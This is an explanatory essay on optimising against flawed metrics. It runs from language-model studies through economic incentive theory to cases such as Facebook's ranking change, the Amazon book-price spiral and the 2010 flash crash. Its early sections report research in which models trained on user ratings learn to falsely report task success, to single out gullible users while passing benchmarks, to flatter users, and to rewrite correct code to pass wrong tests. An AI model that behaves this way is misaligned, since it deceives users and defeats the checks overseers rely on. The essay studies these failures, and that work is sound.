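Companies usually train language models on ratings from paid annotators. They also have reason to use ratings from ordinary users, which are free and show what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model trains on user ratings round after round.

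They used simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each answer, and the researchers trained the first model to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. The model they trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost all the conversations. These covered four situations:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage users who would approve of encouragement.
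- A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails. The model learned to report a success, because the user could not see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- A user asks a political question. The model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied.

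The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found similar increases with models from the Gemma-2 family, including one several times larger.

In a further test with the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and ordinary advice to the rest. It could identify them from background details in the conversation, such as signs that a person depended heavily on the chatbot. The model still treated the two groups differently when the researchers did not tell it that these users were gullible.

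A fault of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves with 2 percent of users, a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The model that had learned to target 2 percent of users scored the same as the original.

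Precautions during training had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to improve its behavior in the therapy conversations. The researchers also had another model remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training, which helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

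The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of bad answers, so the study shows how training on such approval affects a model, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and that repeatedly deploying such models to real users would be costly and could be unethical.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on real users' ratings. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

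OpenAI's first account of the withdrawn model, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes it as overly flattering or agreeable and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explains the training in more detail in its second account. It combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift larger.

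A hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the primary signal still favours the frank one.

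Neither account gives the real weights or measures how much sycophancy each change caused. OpenAI says the thumbs-up data clearly contributed to the sycophancy, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release. Its automated evaluations covered skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

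The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give flattery higher ratings, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. The expert testers judged the model by other standards. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when A/B results look good.

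In its first account, OpenAI also promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery as they do of clickbait. It would help less with a user who comes to depend on praise, because she might still be satisfied a year later, for the same reason as the converted Bob.

The episode is good evidence that real users' ratings can help push a model towards flattery. OpenAI did not report that the model changed what users wanted, or that it singled out susceptible users the way the model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

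### Models that compete for an audience

Approval can also come from an audience that chooses between rival messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each message, the model wrote two versions from a factual source, such as an Amazon product description or a news article. Twenty simulated people picked the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

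Training made the messages more popular in most cases. The largest gain was for social media posts by Qwen3-8B, which won 57.5 percent of comparisons with posts by the untrained model. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
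|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case had a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description did not mention. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78.

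Some of the headline figures are weaker than they look. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise means that Llama's rate of deceptive pitches went from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of them the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's posts is much more convincing, because the rate hardly varied between runs.

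The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, income and education, instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more comparisons. Relative to the untrained models, populism rose by an average of 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 percent.

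El and Zou tested one trained model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This confirms that the pitches became more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. The simulated audiences' preferences didn't change during the experiment. Where false claims helped, they did so by influencing the audience's judgement. Real customers may know more about a product, or return it after finding that a claim was false, and El and Zou acknowledge that such people could penalize fabrications.

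### Reward hacking without further training

Reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward as the agent did in the boat race, usually develops during training. But a language model's output also depends on its context, the text it receives as input, which can include its earlier attempts and their scores. The model can therefore exploit a flaw in the reward without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

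Suppose a company asks a model to write social media posts and to improve each one based on the replies. A mild post gets 20 replies and a sharper one gets 60. Both figures go into the context, so the model writes something sharper still. Engagement and hostility could rise together over an afternoon, and a developer who had tested the model only on single posts would not have seen this.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar result from research in which one model repeatedly revised its work and another judged it. The judge's score could keep rising while the work's true quality fell.

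More recent evidence comes from programming. *COBALT* (2026) gives models incorrect test results for their programs, building on work by Pan and others (2024) on the pressure that feedback in the context puts on a model. The models can edit only the programs, so a model whose program is already correct should leave it unchanged. If it rewrites a correct addition program to pass a test that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, it improves its score by making the program worse. Even the latest models in the study did this kind of thing fairly often. Training on examples with incorrect tests reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Because the flaw is in a test, the study doesn't measure whether models learn to mislead people in the same way.

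Keeping a model's parameters fixed may not make it safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of improving a system against a score: retraining the model, choosing the best of several outputs and revising a lasting prompt. Wahi argues that how far a system moves from its original behaviour can't establish which method is most vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on where the scoring error lies. For instance, choosing the best of ten answers can exploit an error only if at least one of the ten triggers it.

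### Field experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds provide stronger evidence about real people because researchers can randomly assign users to different feeds. Early results suggested little effect on political attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two experiments, published in 2023, on Facebook and Instagram feeds. Nyhan and others reduced people's exposure to sources that shared their politics, and Guess and others reduced the amount of reshared content. Neither change made opinions less polarized.

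Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different result on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

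Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. Nature Asia reports that these users were more likely to follow conservative activists, and that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts while demoting traditional news outlets. The new follows can keep shaping a chronological feed because they determine whose posts it contains.

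This asymmetry may help explain the earlier results. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, which reports nearly 5,000 participants, notes that earlier experiments had tested what happens when users leave an algorithmic feed. Those experiments could have missed an effect that had already taken place. But the platforms and their algorithms also differ, so the X result does not prove that Facebook's feed had changed opinions before researchers altered it. Even on X, the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

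*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ranking algorithms with platforms' default rankings, among users who had agreed to take part. Four were designed to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The algorithms had statistically significant effects on three of the ten outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time spent there. Polarization fell, and the researchers conclude that reducing it did not require giving up engagement. The algorithms had no significant effect on outcomes such as support for partisan violence, mental health and political knowledge.

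These field experiments show that the order of posts can affect some opinions. They don't show that a platform's algorithm changed those opinions because doing so raised its reward, even though engagement and conservative views rose together on X. To test that, researchers would need to vary the reward. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment of this kind, in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings together increased polarization and the reading of ideologically extreme content. The result supports the proposed mechanism, though under simpler conditions than on a commercial platform. An experiment with a few thousand people also doesn't show how publishers and parties would change their posts if everyone had the new feed.

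## When people and institutions adapt to the measure

Publishers and political parties have good reason to change their posts once a new ranking reaches most of their audience. Teachers who learn how an exam is marked and companies whose sales depend on a league table respond similarly, putting more effort into whatever the measure counts. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when a stronger reward makes the result worse and when a measure can still encourage useful work.

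### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The usual economic models had only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' case.

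Suppose a teacher divides ten hours between tested skills, m, and untested skills, u, and the value to her pupils is m × u. On a flat salary, she splits her time evenly, as the school asks, and produces a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the school then pays her for m alone, every hour she moves from u to m raises her pay, so she spends all ten hours on m and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. A more accurate test of m wouldn't help, and neither would doubling the bonus, because she has no more hours to move.

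Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the two tasks compete for the same hours, that the untested task is essential, and that the teacher will do a certain amount of work for a flat salary and divide it as the school asks. They consider contracts that combine a salary with a bonus proportional to measured results, and prove that under these conditions the best one has no bonus. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theory had explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

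In less extreme cases, a small bonus may be best. If the school can measure m perfectly and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus per unit of m is B₁ − kB₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of m and u, and k is the amount of u she gives up for each extra unit of m. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 6 and k is one half, the bonus should be 7. If teaching the tested skills makes the others easier to teach, k is negative. With k at minus one half, the bonus should rise to 13.

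Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who own their outlets, kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit bonus. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the outlet run down, but a franchisee would bear that loss herself. The pattern fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

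A learning system has no equivalent of the flat salary, because a constant reward gives it nothing to learn from. The designer of a video app therefore can't give the system a fixed reward and ask it to balance watch time against everything else. The closest option is to write the policy by hand.

### Applicants who know the rule

A school or a bank also has to choose between people who can study its criteria. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game with two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant:

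1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some applicants and rejects the rest.
2. Contestant sees the rule and can change an applicant's attributes at a cost.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed attributes, and scores a success if the decision is right for the applicant's original ones.

Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so changing an attribute benefits the applicant only if it secures acceptance at a cost below 2.

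In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects on the number of books, parents can fill an attic with unread ones. Suppose the children who deserve a place come from homes with at least 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.05, and a family will buy up to 39 to get in. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family that started with 61 or more gets in. If it raises the bar to 139, it admits exactly the families that started with 100 or more.

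The decisions are now as accurate as they would be if nobody gamed the rule. But a deserving family with 100 books has to buy 39 that nobody will read, and Jury's score leaves out this waste. A deserving family that hasn't heard about the rule, or can't afford the books, loses its place.

The response is easy to anticipate here because the cost depends only on the difference between where a family starts and where it ends up. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and give an efficient method for them that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. They also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it is for spammers to alter their messages. The approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

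With arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

Many organisations keep their criteria secret to avoid the problem. Hardt and colleagues doubt this works for long, because outsiders can infer much of a rule from the decisions it produces.

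### Gaming or real improvement

In the game above, every change an applicant makes is manipulation. But a pupil who responds to an exam by learning the material is doing what the school wants. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator who sees only the results can encourage this kind of effort.

In a hypothetical course, the grade depends on a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour spent copying answers adds 3 to the homework, so cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark. But if the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the pupil studies. If the test counts for 80 percent, an hour spent preparing to cheat on it adds 2.4 points to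 the final grade, more than an hour of study does.

Balancing the weights doesn't always work. If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the pupil could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, with 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights would then make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the pupil can't replace the desired effort with a mixture of activities that takes less time, some weighted sum of the marks will encourage that effort. If she can, no rule that rewards higher marks will encourage it.

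This makes the multitask problem less severe when good work improves several measures at once and each trick improves only one. But the evaluator needs to know how much each kind of effort adds to each measure, and a new trick can suddenly change those numbers.

People also differ in how they respond to the same rule. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants just below a cut-off choose manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work. If improvement takes too much effort, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. Repeated assessment can help. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes work by Harris and others in which improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming does not, so an evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour.

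Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services towards its risk score. Parents who know this may avoid food stamps or public housing that their children need.

### Enron and the electricity market

Companies exploited optimisers in this way before machine learning was common. Manheim gives the example of electricity grids that use software with known criteria to decide which plants run and at what price. An owner who knows the criteria can move prices by choosing when to close a plant for maintenance.

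Suppose a grid needs 150 megawatts, and its software picks the cheapest plants and pays them all the price of the most expensive one it needs. One owner has two 50-megawatt plants that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run. Rivals offer 60 megawatts at $30 and another 100 at $90. With both of the owner's plants running, the price is $30 and the owner makes a profit of $1,000 an hour. If the owner closes one, the grid must buy some of the $90 power, so the price rises to $90 and the remaining plant makes a profit of $3,500 an hour. The software still finds the cheapest way to meet demand from the plants on offer.

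Manheim says Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, profited from planned maintenance in this way, and calls the practice legal. Not all of Enron's trading in California was legal, however. Timothy Belden, who ran its western power trading desk, pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. According to leaked internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, Facebook measured these interactions by giving a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, then adjusting for how the people involved were connected. Before those adjustments, ten substantial comments from people arguing would score 300 points, more than 200 likes.

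Publishers and political parties noticed which posts now spread. The *Journal* reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing well and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative because of the change. The feed then had more hostile posts to rank. Comments also became a poorer sign of meaningful exchange, because publishers and parties were now writing to provoke them.

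The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, from a leaked document, with no comparison group. The team also had a reason to blame Facebook for the party's tone. Facebook told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing long before the platform existed. The documents are good evidence that some publishers and parties believed the ranking rewarded hostility and acted on that belief, but they don't show how much angrier politics became as a result.

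### AI developers and the Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case involves AI companies. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores by giving each model a strength, π, so that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model twice as strong as its rival should win two thirds of their contests. The ranking attracts attention from the press and the industry, so developers have reason to care about it.

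*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. It found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

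Choosing the best of several versions can raise a score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that such a gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is right, but a company with many entries can exploit noise. If luck typically moves a score by ten points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high.

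The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. LMArena's low figure is more convincing as an estimate of the effect of luck alone, because new votes correct a lucky score.

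If voters really prefer one version of a model, new votes will continue to favour it. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong on internal tests, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. The margins of error overlap here too, but some of the gap may be a real difference in appeal. A company that releases the version voters prefer will keep that part of the advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models.

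That is true only to the extent that votes measure quality. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), citing several earlier studies, says that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and do little to ensure accuracy, honesty and safety. OpenAI had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings.

Developers can also train on the Arena's prompts. A company that serves its model through its own connection receives every prompt that visitors send to the model, and many prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of one model on different mixtures of training data. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

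| Share of training data from the Arena | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 percent | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 percent | 49.9 | 65.9 |

LMArena points out that another language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's. The MMLU scores fell only slightly, and they did not fall steadily as the amount of Arena data increased. The training made the model much better at Arena prompts without adding to its general knowledge. Some of that gain may be real conversational skill, which MMLU does not test.

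This makes the ranking less informative for people choosing a model. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. He was speaking of Meta's published benchmarks in general, not the Arena in particular.

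The Arena has also adapted. In its response, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. In the September version of its policy, LMArena (2025) says it lists only generally available models and logs changes to its method. The provisional label addresses scores that are high by luck, but it doesn't address developers fitting a model to voters' tastes.

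Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many of these versions a company can test at once. The programmer Simon Willison argues that withholding scores rewards gaming and hides how well a company usually does at building models. Publishing them would let readers distinguish a company with one excellent model from a company that made 27 attempts.

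### Job applications written and read by language models

A tailored cover letter used to take time to write, and employers treated the effort as a sign of a good candidate. With language models, applicants can produce such letters with almost no effort. In the game with the books, this is like giving families as many free books as they want, so that no cutoff can separate one family from another.

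In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied data from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. They found that employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but not after language models became available. Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to simulate an extreme case in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often, and those from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

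Employers who receive many polished applications can use a language model to sort them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to pick CVs they wrote over others of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted CVs written by humans.

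An applicant now gains by finding out which model the employer uses, even though this has nothing to do with the job. If many applicants do this, the shortlist reflects their ability less and their choice of software more. How much this matters in real hiring depends on how often employers let a model decide alone, which the simulation was not designed to measure.

### Hospital coding and insurers' claim reviews

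In the United States, a hospital's payment often depends on the diagnosis codes it records. A hospital can receive more for treating pneumonia with a recorded complication than for treating pneumonia alone. Hospitals use software to search medical notes for more codes they could justify, and insurers use software to look for claims to reduce or reject.

Hospitals were adapting to payment rules before the current software existed. Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) studied a 1988 reform that changed what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid for many diagnoses. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the diagnosis codes whose payments had risen most, but they did not treat those patients more intensively.

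Some of the most detailed evidence on the insurers' side comes from leaked records. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, a large insurer, used a system to check whether a test matched the diagnosis on the claim, and passed mismatches to company doctors to reject in batches. According to the internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Neither source measures what happens when one side's software adapts to the other's.

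Such a contest could continue even if it helps nobody. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on coding software and collects an extra $3 million. The insurer then spends $1 million on review software and rejects $3 million of claims. Payments return to their original level, the patients' care is the same, and the two organisations are together $2 million poorer. Yet if either dropped its software alone, it would save $1 million and lose $3 million.

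## When independent systems share a market or a network

The designers of programs that share a market or a road network may know nothing about one another, unlike the hospital and the insurer, which know they are opponents. Even if each program follows a rule that works well on its own, the programs together can leave everyone worse off, including their owners.

### A shared threshold

Manheim describes two failures of this kind that can occur without a hostile agent. In accidental steering, several agents change a shared system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, pushing it into a state where a metric no longer tracks the goal. In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible.

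His threshold model shows how accidental steering works. Each agent controls one number, x, and treats it as its metric. All the agents share a goal, G, which depends on the sum of their numbers:

- G = a + Σx if the sum is at or below a threshold T
- G = a − Σx if the sum is above T

Suppose there are five agents, with a = 0 and T = 10. If each agent sets its x to 2, the sum and G are both 10. If one agent then raises its x to 2.1, the sum rises to 10.1 and G drops to −10.1, even though that agent's own metric has gone up.

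Below the threshold, the metric tracks G perfectly, since every 0.1 that an agent adds to x also adds 0.1 to G. An agent that studied its own history would therefore find no warning of the drop. A designer who tested one agent alone would miss it too, because that agent would have to push x above 10, about five times as far as any of the five went. After the drop, any one of them could repair the damage by cutting its x by 0.1, but this would lower its own metric, and it can't see the others' numbers.

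Manheim gives overfishing as an example. Fleets in separate regions each see only their local fish, and the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes a threshold. The fleets usually compete, which makes matters worse, but in the model even agents that want the same result can cross the threshold.

One example of coordination failure is a contest for resources. Suppose two teams in one company divide a pool of computers in proportion to the hours each spends requesting them, and each team has 40 working hours a week. If both spend two hours on requests, they get half the computers each and have 38 hours left to use them. If both spend ten, they still get half each but have only 30 hours left. The company loses 16 hours of work a week, even though both teams want it to succeed.

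### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which he reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

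Both rules had a plausible purpose. The first kept profnath's copy slightly cheaper than its rival's. Eisen's preferred explanation for the second is that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin.

If a rival had held its price at $40, profnath's rule would have charged $39.93 and bordeebook's $50.82. But each rule set its price from the other's, so each daily round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of 26.8 percent. The prices could have settled only if the product of the two multipliers had been 1 or less. The lender whose default rate diverged from its forecasts had the same problem, because each round of its loop enlarged the previous change.

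January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), relaying a CNN report, says that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. His figures imply that Bordeebook's first price in that period was about $2.2 million. Ten daily increases by a factor of 1.2684 would multiply that by about 10.8, taking it to the peak of $23.7 million. At the same rate, the climb from an ordinary price of $135 would have taken about 51 days, and apparently neither seller noticed in that time.

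On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much, so its rule was probably still running. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, as would a comparison with the prices of used copies, which started at $35.54. Manheim cites readers of Eisen's blog who saw that a buyer could exploit such rules by listing a copy at a very low price, waiting for the software to lower the real seller's price in response, and then ordering from that seller.

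### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a more serious case, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of it in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent, and Apple shares at almost $100,000.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces that day's flash crash to a large sale of E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to target a selling rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

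The program thus used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose software buys and sells within very short periods) passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

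In a simplified model of this loop, unrelated traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the last minute's volume was V, the next minute's is 10,000 + 0.09kV. If k is 1, volume settles near 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If k is 5, volume settles near 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640, even though no new long-term buyers have arrived. If k is above 11.1, volume and sales keep growing until something else stops them.

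By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company took more than five hours, using a method that also considered price and time.

The reason the fall ended is less certain. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices rebounded almost immediately. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found another possible reason for the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a fund tracking the same index reached the public data feed later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started soon afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the stale prices had helped drive traders away or were only a symptom of the rush.

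### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that its selling caused the fall. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had rallied during its sale. The rally is weak evidence, because the program kept selling for several minutes after the pause, while prices recovered. The first point is stronger, because if the market usually absorbs such sales, something else must have been different that day.

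The high-frequency traders apparently did not behave differently that day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records of individual E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The final version reports that the most active of them did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their trading rules had done no visible harm earlier in the week, but did harm once a large seller tied its selling speed to the volume they produced.

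Arbitrage traders normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which lets a seller in one market draw on buyers in others. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), offers what they call suggestive evidence that this link between markets broke, so that the fund had to rely on the buyers in its own market, at great cost.

Five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead others (CFTC, 2015). According to the complaint, his software placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and moved them as the price moved, so that they stayed visible but at least three or four price levels away from being filled. On 6 May, according to the complaint, these orders put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for over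 two hours. They made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini between 11:17 a.m. and 1:40 p.m., according to a passage from the government's case quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading. These times appear to be Chicago time, an hour behind New York, so the orders would have stopped about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

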